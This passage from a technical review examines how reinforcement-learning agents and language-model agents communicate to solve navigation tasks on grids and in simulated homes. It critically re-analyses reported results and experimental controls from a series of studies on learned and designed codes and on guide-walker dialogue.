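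A high score doesn't show that the messages help, either. Martinez and colleagues compared the learner's action probabilities with and without a message, and random messages changed them most because they distracted the learner. The frozen informer's influence rose while the learner was improving and then declined. The one-step version of the CIC also misses messages that matter later, such as one that names a room ten steps away. Peters and colleagues describe a version that covers several steps.

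### Sending messages by hand

The researchers trained a learner with a guide on GoToObj and on GoToLocal, where the room also contains other objects. They stopped training when the CIC was highest, worked out which action usually followed each message, and then sent messages in the guide's place.

On GoToObj, when the researchers sent w0 w0 four times, the learner turned round on the spot, which they call a pirouette. For a "waltz", they sent w1 w2, w1 w2, w1 w1 and repeated this sequence four times, and the learner walked in a loop. Each sequence presumably made it take two steps forward and turn, which traces a square.

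To measure how often the learner followed messages, Mul and colleagues sent it 500 random ones, each strongly associated with one action. The learner took the expected action 76% of the time on GoToObj and 72% on GoToLocal. The paper gives no baseline, but a learner that ignored the messages and chose at random among the seven actions would match one time in seven, or one in three if it only turned or moved forward. The messages therefore clearly had an effect. Random messages often conflict with what is in view, for instance by sending the learner forward when its target is on the left, and the researchers suggest that this explains many of the cases where the learner did not take the expected action.

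They chose the moment when the learner was most responsive to messages, and a fully trained learner would probably follow them less often. Their phrase book also applies to only one guide. In the plots, w0 w0 goes with one action for the guide trained on GoToObj and another for the guide trained on PutNextLocal. Codes from separate training runs usually have this problem.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar test with ordinary words. The agents, which hunted prey, had learned a human-defined language. When researchers told them that prey was to the north, south, east or west, they generally became more likely to move that way. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to go left without any message.

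### One symbol for a whole trip

In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), by Kajić, Aygün and Precup, the sender sees the goal on a 5×5 grid and sends a single symbol, which stays available to the receiver for the whole trip. The receiver always starts in the centre and sees its own position but not the goal. Both agents get a point if the receiver reaches the goal. The game can end at random after any step, which favours short routes. It lasts 3, 5 or 10 steps on average.

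The team ran about 180,000 experiments with five arrangements of walls and between 3 and 64 possible messages. The pairs came close to the best possible score and did about as well as a single agent that could see the goal. The pairs often learned faster, though the researchers think this may be because they had not tuned the single agent as well.

Each extra message helped up to a point. In a layout called Pong, which has narrow corridors, the benefit stopped at about four messages, and in the other four layouts at eight or nine. These are roughly the numbers of shortest routes needed to cover every possible goal. In the empty room, for example, eight squares lie exactly three steps from the centre. One shortest route can pass through only one of them, so the sender needs at least eight routes. (This explanation is not in the paper.)

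To read the code, the researchers put the goal on every square in turn, recorded the sender's symbol and coloured the map accordingly. Neighbouring squares usually got the same symbol, and the number of symbols determined what kind of region each one covered:

- With three, a symbol stood for a broad area, such as everything left of the centre in Pong or right of the centre in the layout with two rooms.
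- With four, the symbols matched the rooms in the four-room layout and divided the empty room into equal areas.
- With nine, most symbols stood for a route, so that all the goals along one shortest path shared a symbol. A few stood for a single square.

They also studied the receiver by giving it each symbol on each square and noting which way it preferred to go. In the empty room with four symbols, it swept through the region in question and visited every square there once. Each region has six squares, so this search takes 3.5 steps on average, compared with 2.5 for a receiver that knows exactly where the goal is. (These averages are not in the paper.)

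The layout mattered most when symbols were scarce. With only three or four symbols, pairs did better in layouts whose walls left few alternative routes (a correlation of 0.42). The Pong layout has only 14 shortest paths from the centre to all the goals, while the empty room has 64. A receiver in a corridor has few ways to go wrong, so a vague message is enough. With plenty of symbols, pairs instead did better in layouts with more alternative routes.

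### Several senders for one receiver

In other runs, two to five senders all saw the goal, and each sent a symbol without knowing what the others had sent. Two senders with two symbols each divided the work, though they shared only the reward. In Pong, one used its symbols for up and down and the other for left and right, so "up" and "left" together identified a corner region.

The researchers call this a basic form of compositional structure, in which the meaning of the whole message follows from the meanings of its parts. Human languages have far more of it. But the team had already split the channel between independent senders, which makes a division of labour likely, as it did in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, a later experiment with two and four senders.

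With five senders, some contributed far more than others. When the researchers replaced one sender's symbol at a time with a random one, performance fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the sender. In some of the runs with the largest drops, one sender had split the whole grid into halves. The team suspects that this is a by-product of training and sees no clear benefit in it.

### Codes that worked but had no readable rule

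Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had shown earlier that success at a task doesn't bring a readable code with it. Their game has no navigation. An answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner has to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, and the two agents exchange single symbols over two rounds. Every pair got perfect scores on the objects it trained on. The researchers then tested them on the fifth of the objects that they had held back, while they restricted the channel more and more:

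| Channel | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 symbols for each agent | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 symbols for the questioner, 12 for the answerer | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 for the questioner, 4 for the answerer, and no memory for the answerer | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Some objects had more than one such pair, and the agents had no agreed pair for a new object.

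In the middle setting, the questioner used its first symbol to signal which two attributes it wanted, and the answerer used its two symbols together to number the 16 possible answers. The same symbol meant different things in different rounds and for different questions, so the agents did not develop words with fixed meanings, even though the setting seemed suited to them, with three attributes to ask about and twelve values to report.

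In the most restricted setting, the answerer couldn't tell the rounds apart, so each of its symbols had to mean the same thing each time it answered the same question. The questioner now used one symbol to ask about colour, one for shape and one for style. If it asked about colour, the answer 1 always meant blue. Someone with this small dictionary could predict a conversation about an object the agents had never seen.

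All six percentages in the table are multiples of 1/78, which fits a test of 13 objects with six questions each. The test was therefore small, but the rise from 20 correct answers to 58 is too large to be due to chance. The researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory in the same step, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

Later researchers have questioned the lesson. *Emergent communication at scale* argues that shrinking the problem can have unexpected effects and that researchers should use larger games. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that many invented codes are compositional after all, but that the usual measures miss this because of variation, such as having several ways to express the same thing. It finds that more regular codes generalise better early in training, and that the link disappears once a code is regular enough to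 generalise reliably. This fits the synonyms in Kottur and colleagues' first setting, but that code still failed on three out of four new questions.

### Do the navigation codes only name a move or a place?

The grid codes may be readable because each message does little more than name the next move or a place. This explanation fits Mul and colleagues' guide almost perfectly, since the bottleneck forces every message to determine an action. They also found that particular messages corresponded to the target being ahead, on the left or on the right. As in CoMON, these messages could be reports of the target's position or orders to move, since an agent with its target on the left usually turns left.

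*Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (Barde, Karch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar code in a grid where one agent knows what to build and the other moves the blocks. The guiding agent sends a message at every step, and the researchers describe the code as low-level and high-frequency. Pairs that had learned only to place blocks at given locations could build more complex shapes without further training, with a success rate of 0.85. The code seems to transfer because the same step-by-step instructions work whatever the shape.

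Kajić and colleagues' code needs the second half of the explanation, because the symbol stays the same throughout the trip while the moves change. Each symbol stands for a region or a route, but the receiver always starts in the centre, so "the left side" and "go left" amount to the same thing. Starting the receiver in a corner would distinguish the two meanings, because a receiver that treats the symbol as a place would still head for the correct region. The CoMON probes also suggest that messages describe places, since they found the goal's position in the oracle's messages but no strong sign of the best next action.

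Kottur and colleagues' results show that having few things to name isn't enough to make a code readable. Their 64 objects are as easy to list as the 24 goals on an empty 5×5 grid, and a person with a long enough table could have looked up every message in the first code. But that code had no rule that covered new objects. Kajić and colleagues didn't test for such a rule, because their sender trained on every square. The sender received the goal as a position in a list, with nothing to mark two squares as neighbours, so its symbol for a square left out of training would probably have been arbitrary.

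Neighbouring squares shared a symbol in the grid, probably because a receiver walking to one goal passes through others, so grouping them does little harm. In the object game, the agents got the same penalty for one wrong attribute as for two, so they had no reason to give similar objects similar messages. If so, the grid codes were readable partly because of the task.

A readable code that names neither a move nor a fixed place would count against the explanation. Kottur and colleagues' final code is one, since its symbols stand for colours, shapes and styles, though the researchers got it only by restricting the agents heavily. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) describes another. The sender sees five neighbouring numbers from a longer row, with the target number blanked out, and the receiver sees the whole row and must pick the target from a few candidates.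 The agents learned messages such as "one to the right of 9", which locate the target relative to a landmark, wherever that landmark is. The researchers worked out a dictionary from how often parts of messages occurred with particular numbers and positions. When they sent messages built from it, the receiver chose correctly more than 78% of the time, about as often as Mul and colleagues' learner obeyed the messages it was sent. However, the receiver doesn't have to move, so this shows only that agents can have a readable code for spatial relations. No such code has yet guided an agent through a building.

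To test directly whether the BabyAI guide's messages carry more than the next action, researchers could check whether they differ consistently between situations that call for the same action but have different targets. Sending fewer messages would push the guide to convey more in each one, because a message that has to last for ten steps can't just name the next one. Mul and colleagues wanted to loosen the link between messages and actions in future work. In *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, Unger and Bruni (2020) turned BabyAI into a sender-receiver game and found that longer intervals between messages encourage more abstract meanings.

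## Learned codes against designed ones in two recent grid experiments

Mul's and Kajić's teams could read the codes their agents invented, but neither team checked whether a code written by a person would have worked better. Two recent experiments on small grids made that comparison, with opposite results. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, reports that a learned code beat a designed one. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Engineered over Emergent Communication in MARL*, report that a designed message beat a learned one by a wide margin. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the team later revised the paper under the title *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*.)

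### Meeting at a treasure

Zhang's two agents start at fixed corners of a 5×5 grid and must stand on a randomly placed treasure at the same moment. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. At every step it moves one square or stays put, and sends one of four symbols, which reaches the partner a step later. The pair earns 10 points for meeting at the treasure and loses 1 for every step. An episode ends after 100 steps if they haven't met.

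In the learned condition, a small network chooses the symbol, and training determines what the symbols mean. In the designed condition, a fixed rule selects the symbol for the treasure's quadrant relative to the sender, such as "up and to the right". Zhang ran each condition ten times, for 500 episodes a run. Over the last 100 episodes, pairs with the learned code averaged 28.7 steps and pairs with the designed code averaged 43.2.

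The designed pairs took 50.5% more steps than the learned pairs, so the learned pairs took 33.6% fewer. Zhang reports the difference as a 50.5% advantage, and the paper's conclusion wrongly gives it as "50.5% fewer steps".

### The best strategy needs no messages

Both agents can see the treasure, so each can walk straight to it and wait. The pair finishes when the agent with the longer walk arrives, and no code could make them finish sooner. This takes at most 8 steps, with an average of 5.6 if the agents start at opposite corners and 5.2 if they start at neighbouring ones. (These figures and the next few are not in the paper.) The agents also acted at random one time in ten during these episodes, which would add a step or two.

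The learned pairs therefore took about five times as long as a pair needs without communicating. They had learned something, since two agents moving at random would usually run out of time. But Zhang doesn't report how often the pairs met, and the averages could include many failures. If successful episodes took about six steps, an average of 28.7 steps would mean about one episode in four ran to the 100-step limit, and an average of 43.2 would mean four in ten did.

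The designed code also adds little information. An agent that starts in the bottom left corner and walks directly to the treasure always has it above, to the right, or both, so the symbol hardly changes on the way. Yet each of the four symbols made up about a quarter of the messages in the designed condition, which suggests that these agents often wandered past the treasure.

The learned pairs may have done better because their messages varied less, with two symbols making up 77% of them. A network that receives a changing but useless input has to learn to ignore it, and random messages distracted the learners in Martinez and colleagues' experiment. A control group of silent pairs would test this explanation, but Zhang did not run one. If silent pairs did as well as the learned ones, the learned code would have contributed nothing, and the gap Zhang found would measure the harm done by the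 designed code.

### What the measurements of the code can bear

Zhang also takes the learned code's entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols are, as a sign that the code is richer. Zhang reports 2.6 bits for the learned code and 1.8 for the designed one. But the entropy of four symbols can't exceed 2 bits, the value when all four are equally common. If two symbols account for 77% of messages, the maximum is 1.8 bits, so the learned code was probably less varied than the designed one. A value of 2.6 would be possible if it covered both agents' symbols jointly, but Zhang defines the measure on the distribution of single symbols.

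A probe predicted the sender's situation from its symbol 58% of the time for the learned code, against 25% for chance and 100% for the designed code. The designed code scores 100% automatically because its symbol is a label for the situation. The 58% shows what Lowe and colleagues call positive signalling. But an untrained network would also turn different positions into different symbols with some regularity, so the probe doesn't show that the agents agreed on anything.

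Lazaridou and Baroni write that when messages are only an aid to the task, the first question is whether the agents use them at all. Zhang's results don't show whether the agents in that experiment did, because Zhang never changed a message to see whether the receiver would act differently.

### The argument about the language of thought

Zhang designed the experiment to test the language of thought hypothesis, an idea from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines it as the claim that thinking occurs in a mental language. Words in this language combine into sentences, and a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they combine. Jerry Fodor revived the idea in 1975.

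Zhang starts from a thought experiment in which two agents develop a private code that works well, and researchers then force them to use one that people can understand. If the agents' thinking were already language-like, Zhang argues, the switch should reduce their performance only a little. A large drop would suggest that they think in some other format.

Zhang trained one set of pairs with the learned code and another with the designed code, and no pair switched codes, so the result compares two courses of training. Switching trained pairs to the designed code would not settle the matter either. A pair given unfamiliar symbols fails at first regardless of how its agents think, just as a walker fails with a guide from another training run. To blame the designed code, one would have to show that switching to it lowers performance more than switching to another pair's learned code.

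The hypothesis is also about the format of thought inside one mind, and a code passed between two agents is weak evidence about that. Someone who thinks in a mental language still has to learn French to speak it, and may do badly at first. The two codes also don't differ in the relevant way, because both consist of single symbols from the same set of four, and neither has words that combine into sentences.

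Even firm evidence that these agents navigate without anything language-like would do little to weaken the language of thought hypothesis, which concerns the kinds of belief, reasoning and planning that people express in sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widespread view in cognitive science that minds use several formats, including map-like ones, and Fodor himself allowed for images alongside mental sentences.

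Zhang accepts some of this, describing the fixed code as a simple mapping rather than a natural language and proposing a richer artificial language as the next test. The result still supports a modest claim, that small, briefly trained networks did better in this task when the symbols came from their own networks than when they came from the quadrant rule. The extra input could have caused this by affecting how the networks learned, without any communication.

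### Splitting two goals

In the experiment by Hill and colleagues, two agents and two goals appear at random on a grid, and the agents succeed when each stands on a different goal. They get 1 point for succeeding, lose 0.1 when both stand on the same goal and lose 0.01 per step. In the main tests, an agent sees a goal only within two squares, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The team shuffled the order in which one agent saw the goals, so the pair couldn't agree in advance that one would take the first goal and the other the second.

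Messages are useful here because one agent may have found a goal the other hasn't, and each needs to know which goal its partner will take. The researchers compared two kinds of agent.

The first kind uses an ordinary network that takes in what the agent sees and its partner's last message, then outputs an action and a new one-bit message. The network has to learn a use for the bit from the reward alone.

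The second kind builds its message in stages:

1. It encodes what it sees and its partner's last message as a list of numbers, the "state".
2. It chooses its real action from this state.
3. It also imagines three steps ahead. Its own policy picks a hypothetical action, a learned model predicts the next state, and the process repeats.
4. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each imagined step, compresses the three steps into a message.
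5. The message has eight parts, each one of eight symbols, and reaches the partner at the next step.

Pairs of the second kind did far better:

| Grid | No communication | One learned bit | Message built from a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The team concludes that engineered communication scales better than emergent codes. On the larger grid, which has more than twice as many squares, success with the planned message barely fell, while success with the learned bit fell by more than half.

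### Who designed the designed message

Hill and colleagues call the second message engineered, but they fixed only the mechanism that produces it. The eight symbols got their meanings through training on the same reward, so by the usual definition the second message is also an emergent code. Zhang's quadrant rule is a fully designed code, because a person chose its meanings. The two studies don't really disagree, since they compare different things.

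It isn't clear that the message describes a plan, either. Both versions of the paper describe training with a single reward-based loss, so the model of the next state doesn't seem to be trained to predict what actually happens next. An earlier system by Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds messages from imagined steps in much the same way, but it trained its predictions on the observations and actions that followed.

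The messages also differ in size. The planned message has eight parts with eight possible symbols each, which makes 24 bits, while the learned message has one bit. Hill and colleagues tried giving the agents with learned messages a wider channel, but none that used two bits or more reached even 1% success. They suggest that a larger set of messages adds noise to learning. That can't fully explain the failure, because the planned message has almost 17 million possible values and the agents using it trained well. Something else in the planned-message design must have made the wide channel learnable, but the results don't show whether it was the imagined steps or only the extra layers between the input and the message.

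The learned bit seems to have done very little. On a 6×6 grid where both agents could see both goals, pairs went directly to different goals 89.4% of the time, and 88.6% when the researchers replaced every message with a constant zero. When the agents could see only three squares, the figures were 31.89% and 30.26%. Hill and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement from communication, but the differences are under two percentage points and they don't give the number of test episodes. They don't report a zeroed-message test for the planned message. In the first version of the paper, an agent also uses its own new message to choose its action, so planning could have helped it even if its partner ignored the message.

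Kim and colleagues ran the missing control in a hunting game, where agents that imagined their next steps but sent nothing did worse than agents that sent a message built from those steps. All the learned messages in a given task were the same size, five numbers in the hunting game and three in the other two tasks, and the plan-based message still did best. These results support the idea behind Hill and colleagues' message better than their own experiment does. But the plan-based message also partly described the present. When hunters could see only their surroundings, the attention mechanism gave 32% of the weight to the current step and between 14% and 22% to each of the four imagined steps.

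The 0% for silent pairs is also suspicious. A silent agent can wander until it sees a goal, walk to it and stay there. If both agents find a goal in time, they will end up on different goals in nearly half of cases. On the smaller grid, this strategy could well match the 30.8% that the one-bit pairs achieved. So the 0% probably reflects a training failure and doesn't show that the task is impossible without messages.

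### What each study held fixed

| | Zhang | Hill and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use for a message | none for a pair that plays well | sharing sightings and choosing goals |
| Learned message | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Designed message | 2 bits, meaning fixed by a rule | 24 bits, meaning learned |
| Difference between the networks | only the source of the symbol | planning and message layers added on one side |
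| Silent pairs | not tested | 0% |

Zhang's comparison is cleaner because it changed only where the symbols came from and kept the channel and the learning method the same. But in Zhang's task, the symbols have nothing useful to convey. Hill and colleagues chose a task in which messages matter, but they changed the message size and the network at the same time. A test of learned against designed codes needs equal channels, as in Zhang's experiment, and a task in which messages matter, as in Hill and colleagues' experiment.

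### Equal channels on a task that needs them

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, criticise Hill and colleagues for comparing channels of different sizes, and instead compare learned and designed codes at 2 bits per decision each. In each of their three simulated robot tasks, only the sender is given the target, which is one of four places. The designed sender always sends the symbol for the target, so only the receiver has to learn. The learned sender has the same four symbols but has to learn how to use them.

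In the first task, a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. This is close to the four-direction game with a guide and a walker. In the second, two robot arms carry a bar to a place that only one of them knows, and the other arm can't see the bar. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles. The average success rates over 25 training runs were:

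| Task | Silent | Learned code | Designed code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone and vehicle | 0.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Two arms, one bar | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| Two humanoids, one box | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The humanoids needed no code because each could sense the other's direction through the box. The silent vehicle scored zero because it learned to stand still and take a small penalty at each step until time ran out. A simple program that drove to one of the four sectors without any message reached the goal 24.2% of the time, and Chauhan and Bera use that rate, not zero, as the baseline. Hill and colleagues' silent pairs may have learned a similarly poor strategy.

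On the navigation task, the learned code came within two points of the designed one. The gap was wider with the two arms, where learned messages were not reliably better than no messages. RIAL, the reward-based method that failed on the digit task in Foerster and colleagues' experiment, did better there, at 69.1%, but was still well below the designed code.

Chauhan and Bera attribute the failure to the difficulty of finding a code. When they paired an untrained sender with a receiver that had already learned to follow the designed symbols, success rose from 56.2% to 85.7%. So the channel could carry a good enough code, and the agents could keep using one once they had it, but they usually failed to find one when both had to learn from scratch. Chauhan and Bera point out that the rise overstates the benefit of a trained receiver, because these runs also started with movement already learned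 and had twice as much total training.

Hill and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. A person who knows what the receiver needs can spare two agents a hard search by fixing the symbols' meanings or by shaping how the messages are built. This helps most when the task is hard to learn in other ways. The tests with equal channels do not support Zhang's conclusion that a learned code is more efficient because it suits the way neural networks work, since the designed code did at least as well in all three tasks.

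A designed code can also contain the wrong information. Chauhan and Bera prove that, under a tight limit on message size, the best message depends on what would change the receiver's decision, not on everything the sender sees. In one small family of test problems, a code that described the situation as accurately as possible lost 47% of the benefit of communicating. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that agents that sent their raw observations and actions did no better than silent ones. The useful message in Chauhan and Bera's tasks was easy to guess because it was one of four places. The vehicle's learned code was less tidy and mixed the goal's sector with the direction to steer.

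## Agents that navigate by talking in ordinary language

The Talk the Walk networks of 2018 learned their English from about 10,000 human dialogues, and their best pair won half its games. Researchers now use language models that learned English from vast amounts of other text. Two of these models can play guide and walker without training on the task, and they write clear sentences easily. They still often get lost, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help to explain why.

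### A walker who can't see the map

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of language models solve four kinds of puzzle by conversation. One is a simplified version of the Map Task from linguistics. The map is a 5×5 grid with a destination and four to seven obstacles, and a program checks that a route exists. One model, the guide, sees the map but can't move. The other, the walker, can step north, south, east or west but can't see it. Both are copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They take turns, and the pair fails if the walker hasn't reached the destination after 30 turns.

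The pairs succeeded in 55 of 100 runs, and the median successful run took 19 turns. That is slow, because an agent can take up to ten actions in one turn. The guide could describe the whole route in one message, and the walker could follow most or all of it in the next turn. Most pairs probably went a step or two at a time instead. Successful runs averaged 20.1 turns, well short of the limit, with a standard deviation of only 3.2, so the pairs that failed were probably stuck and would not have succeeded with a few more turns.

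Hernandez and Wilson compare the 55% with about 87% for people. They took the human figure from related studies that used other formats, and they call the comparison directional.

A walker with no guide would be a more useful comparison, but the paper doesn't report one. On an empty 5×5 grid, a walker moving at random needs about 54 moves on average to reach a random square (this calculation is not in the paper). At ten actions a turn, a walker could make up to 150 moves before time ran out. So the 55% doesn't show how much the conversation helped, and a walker that ignored the guide and kept moving might have done better.

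### What went wrong in the conversations

To classify the failures, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o read all 400 conversations from the four puzzles and describe each error in general terms. They grouped the 1,621 descriptions by similarity into six types. The last column below is calculated from the percentages they give for each puzzle and does not appear in their paper.

| Type of failure | What the agents do | Share of all errors | Errors on the Map Task |
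| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | declare progress or success without checking | 34.7% | 60 to 160 |
| Feedback integration | get an error message and carry on as before | 21.2% | at most 125 |
| Grounding | send vague or repetitive messages | 17.4% | at most 50 |
| Progress tracking | lose track of what they have tried | 15.1% | about 120 |
| Spatial reasoning | plan moves that the map rules out | 6.0% | about 80 |
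| Visual interpretation | misread the screenshot | 5.6% | at most 3 |

In one Map Task run, the guide could see every obstacle and still sent the walker into one. In another, the guide told the walker to go right, learned an obstacle was in the way, and then sent the walker down a square and right again into a second obstacle. Losing track of earlier moves was a much bigger problem on this task than vague wording.

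Across the four puzzles, failure to use feedback most clearly distinguished failed conversations from successful ones, appearing in 78.5% of failures and 21.5% of successes. Part of that gap may arise because failed conversations run longer and leave more room for errors. GPT-4o also judged its own conversations, and may have missed the same spatial mistakes when grading that it missed when playing.

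Hernandez and Wilson then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, one for each type of failure. For instance, the agents had to state what each piece of feedback meant for their plan, and to change strategy after two failures. Success on the Map Task rose from 55% to 68%, but a gain that size could easily be chance with only 50 new runs (p = 0.16). Over all four puzzles, success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.019). Successful walks took as many turns as before, 20.7 on average. The instructions target failures from these same puzzles, so they may help less on a new one.

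### Newer models, and a guide who can watch

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, ran a fuller Map Task with four models newer than GPT-4o, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. As in the original, the follower has a map without the route and must draw it from the guide's messages. The follower can also erase and start again. The pair has 120 steps, and the score is the accuracy of the drawn route, where 1 is perfect.

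Chen and colleagues tried three conditions. In the first, the guide knows about the drawing only from what the follower writes. The main text and the appendix describe this condition differently, but the scores fit the appendix. In the second, messages can have at most six words. In the third, the guide can see the drawing as it grows. The first score in each cell is for agents with an ordinary prompt, and the second is for agents whose prompt also explained research on how people collaborate.

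| Model | Guide can't see the drawing | Six-word messages | Guide sees the drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.45 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.56 |
| Llama-4 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.27 |

Many of these differences look like noise. The extra prompt seems to help Claude a lot in one column and hurt it in the next. The result for GPT-5.5 is much more convincing, because all four scores without a view of the drawing are close to 0.5 and both scores with one are close to 1.

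Letting the guide see the drawing also changed how the GPT-5.5 pairs worked. With the ordinary prompt, they exchanged 12 messages when the guide couldn't see the drawing and 33 when it could. With the view, 36% of the follower's drawing actions were corrections, whereas without it the follower never erased anything. So the guide could describe the route and the follower could draw it, provided that someone noticed the mistakes. Without the view, their ideas of the route apparently diverged, and neither asked the questions that would have revealed this.

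The agents' confidence was high even when they were wrong. After every action, Chen and colleagues asked the agents about the state of the task and recorded their confidence in the answers. GPT-5.5's confidence was 0.93 when about half the route was right and 0.94 when nearly all of it was. Llama-4's confidence was 0.95 when its accuracy was 0.05.

Models stronger than GPT-5.5 now exist, and they may track their partners better. However, *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) does not test this, because it evaluates GPT-6 Astra as a single agent that follows written instructions.

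### Asking for help in simulated homes

A 5×5 grid leaves out most of what makes real navigation hard. In *VLNVerse*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built 263 simulated homes with realistic physics and tested agents in them, giving each agent a short description of its goal. In one version, the agent can also question a second language model, the "oracle", which gives it information about the surroundings and advice on where to go. The agent runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters that was not trained on the task.

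On about 200 sampled routes, asking questions raised the success rate of an agent that keeps a map of its travels from 42.2% to 67.0% and shortened its average path from 40.9 to 25.4 metres. An agent that keeps a written summary instead reached 84.6% with questions. Giving the first agent a photograph of the goal raised its success rate only to 42.6%.

These scores come from a lenient setting in which the agent jumps between points and passes through obstacles. Lin and colleagues also tested a similar agent that had no oracle. Its success fell from 25.5% to 16.7% when it had to move physically and a noticeable collision ended the episode. They do not report how well the oracle can locate the agent from its questions, which was the hard part of Talk the Walk.

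DialNav keeps that difficulty, and conversation didn't help its first pairs of networks in unfamiliar homes. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* attributes this mainly to a shortage of training dialogues. People had produced about 2,000 of them at a cost of $7,500. The follow-up team made 238,000 more for about $400, in three steps:

1. They joined two to four routes from existing collections, in which each route already had written instructions.
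2. At each join, an image model described the view. The description served as the navigator's question, and the existing instructions served as the guide's answer.
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each pair as natural conversation.

The new dialogues alone raised success in unfamiliar homes only from 14.5% to 18.3%. The team then trained the navigator on whole routes, with new answers arriving on the way, and had it practise getting back on course after its own mistakes. This raised success to 25.7%, and a better network for locating the navigator raised it to 29.1%. In homes the agents had seen in training, success rose from 30.8% to 58.2%.

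In unfamiliar homes, the final system's guide was off by 11.5 metres on average when estimating the navigator's location, even when it read questions that people had written. Its estimate was within three metres only 35% of the time. This is probably one reason the pair does so much worse there.

### Exact data, generated sentences and casual speech

None of these experiments shows what language itself costs, because none of them compares a sentence with the same information in another form. Sacco, Scofano and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Ask the Way*, made that comparison. Their robot has to find a particular person in a simulated home without a map. Several people are walking around, and when the robot comes close to someone and faces them, it finds out whether this is the right person. If not, it gets a message with up to five pieces of information:

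- whether the speaker has seen the target
- how long ago
- where, relative to the speaker
- which way the target was heading
- the speaker's own recent path, as up to 100 points

In the exact version, the message is a list of numbers. A separate network, trained on 2.4 million such messages, converts the numbers into an estimate of where the target is now. The robot's navigation network uses this estimate as one more sensor reading.

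In the language version, the model Qwen3-8B turns the numbers into a sentence, such as "I saw them about 4 m in front of me", and another network, trained on 7,000 of these sentences, learns to estimate the target's position from the words alone. The sentences never name rooms, because Sacco and colleagues wanted the robot to reason about directions and not look up a room name such as "kitchen".

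The researchers also tested whether this network could handle directions from people. They showed each of 20 participants 50 pictured situations and asked them to direct the robot. The replies were simpler and vaguer than the generated ones, for example "I met him 10 seconds ago". In the navigation test, the simulation paused whenever the robot asked for help, and a person answered in casual language.

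Each automated test used 400 episodes in 12 homes that the robot had not trained in. The test with casual language used 100 episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finds the target and then follows it at a distance of one to two metres for long enough.

| What the robot gets | Target found | Episode success | Steps to find the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 71% | 14% | 618 |
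| Exact data, fed straight to the navigation network | 70% | 14% | 608 |
| Exact data, through the trained network | 78% | 24% | 572 |
| Generated sentences | 78% | 20% | 546 |
| People's casual sentences | 72% | 23% | 620 |

Replacing numbers with generated sentences therefore lowered episode success by four percentage points and did not change the share of targets found. Sacco and colleagues conclude that the policy is highly robust to casual language, because 23% is statistically indistinguishable from the 24% with exact data.

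The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. With 100 episodes, a success rate of 23% has a standard error of about four points, so the test was too small to distinguish 24% from 18%. The messages are also supposed to help the robot find someone, but with casual language it found the target 72% of the time in 620 steps, practically the same as the silent robot.

The gain in episode success may have come from something other than the information in the messages. Robots that asked for help collided with people in 51% of episodes with either exact data or casual language, compared with 64% for the silent robot. Sacco and colleagues attribute the difference to the robots learning to move safely around people as they approach them to ask questions. The results don't include a control with random messages, which would separate this effect from the effect of the information.

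Tests with parts of the message hidden suggest another explanation. With the full message, the robot found the target 78% of the time. Hiding the place where the speaker had last seen the target lowered this rate to 77%, while hiding the speaker's path left it at 78% and made the search shorter. Hiding the answer to "Have you seen them?" had the largest effect, lowering the rate to 73%. If that answer is the most useful part of the message, a casual reply loses little, because people nearly always include it.

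### The cost in turns

In the DialNav follow-up, people and networks had the same kind of task, so their conversations are easier to compare. Two people used an average of 1.9 questions and answers per game, over a walk of about 26 stopping points. The final pair of networks used 4.7 in familiar homes and 11.1 in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar homes the pair made 21 moves per game, asking about one question for every two moves, and still failed seven times in ten.

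Han and colleagues found earlier that extra questions stop helping after three or four. They suggest that the navigator can't make good use of a longer conversation. If so, the questions in unfamiliar homes are mostly a sign that the navigator is lost, since it asks whenever its confidence in the next move drops below a threshold.

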